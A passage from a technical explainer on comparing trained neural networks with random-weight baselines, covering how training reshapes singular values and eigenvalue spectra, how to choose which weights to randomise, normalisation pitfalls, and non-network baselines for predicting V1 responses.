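where $h_\mu$ is the layer's input for training example $\mu$, $e_\mu$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's pre-activations, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every row of $\Delta W$ is a combination of the same few vectors $h_\mu$, so the rows are no longer independent. The errors $e_\mu$ depend on the weights of the later layers, which ties the layers together as well. One can no longer hold the input fixed and average over the weights.

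Such a change can be small in every weight and still largely determine the direction that the matrix stretches most. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and independent mean-zero entries of variance $1/1000$ has a largest singular value of about 2. Adding $3\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unrelated unit vectors, changes a typical entry by about 0.003, a tenth of its random size of 0.03. But the largest singular value rises to about 3.3, and the direction that the matrix stretches most is now close to $v$.

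The exact spectra change too. In the matrix $A \otimes I$ of a random transformer, the identity reflects the unrelated weights of different pixels in a patch. A network trained on photographs must give neighbouring pixels similar values, which it can do by giving them similar weight vectors. Suppose that, across many trained networks, the weights for the two pixels of a patch have correlation 0.9, and for simplicity that they remain independent of the features. The identity then becomes

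$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. With the four-pixel example from the section on transformers, where $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the results are as follows.

| Pattern | Random weights | Correlated weights |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 3 | 5.7 |
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 3 | 0.3 |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | 1 | 1.9 |
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | 1 | 0.1 |

The repeated eigenvalues, which came from the architecture alone, have split. The architecture doesn't determine the 0.9, so we have to measure it. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* made this kind of measurement when it found correlated filters in a trained residual network.

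Some symmetries survive training. For example, when a hidden layer's neurons are interchangeable, the average of its output second-moment matrix over many trained networks still has the two-eigenvalue form. This average is useless for studying what the layer learned, because neuron 5 has a different role in each network. The kernel is a better choice because renumbering the neurons doesn't change it.

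### Choosing a baseline

The claim under test determines which weights to randomise. If the claim is about what a language model's layers compute, the baseline should keep the trained embeddings. If it is about the whole model, the embeddings should be random too. Stored normalisation statistics are also part of the trained state, though they are easy to forget. Leutenegger compared two copies of one random network that differed only in whether batch normalisation used statistics from real images. In one person's V1, the copies differed by 0.047 under similarity analysis, which was larger than the 0.028 gap between the untrained and trained networks. Under the fitted readout, the copies differed by only 0.002.

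Normalisation can distort the trained side of a comparison as well. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) originally concluded that two biologically inspired learning rules preserve a network's resemblance to V1 better than ordinary training. A correction withdrew the claim because a software fault had left those networks normalising each batch by its own statistics. With the fault fixed, the network trained by predictive coding, one of the two rules, lost more resemblance to V1 than the network with ordinary training.

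Heap and colleagues found that noise matched to the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained models more than the initial checkpoints did, especially in the size of the latents in larger models. They suspect that training changes the size of the weights, so an initial checkpoint differs from the trained model in scale as well as in what it has learned. But matching the variance of the entries does not match the singular values. In the example above, the largest singular value is 3.3 for the altered matrix and about 2.0 for noise with the same variance. Multiplying the trained matrix by a random rotation on each side keeps all its singular values but scrambles the directions, so it is a stricter test of whether the learned directions matter.

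Networks initialised from fresh seeds show what the architecture produces in general, but identifying what a trained model may have inherited from its own initialisation requires its initial checkpoint. The token preferences that SeedPrint detects, for example, would disappear in an average over fresh seeds.

A statistic is useful for this comparison only if it can distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. In large models, token entropy could do this but the interpretability scores of Heap and colleagues could not. For brain data, Leutenegger recommends normalising responses within each session, reporting how the ranking changes under other choices, and repeating the comparison on a second dataset.

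It also helps to include a baseline that isn't a network. In NSD, two simple maps of each image, one of brightness and one of local contrast, predicted V1 with a median correlation of 0.417. The trained network reached 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342. In THINGS, adding the trained network's features to the two maps lowered the correlation from 0.106 to 0.090. That fit used a single penalty for both sets of features, which could have hidden a small contribution from the network.
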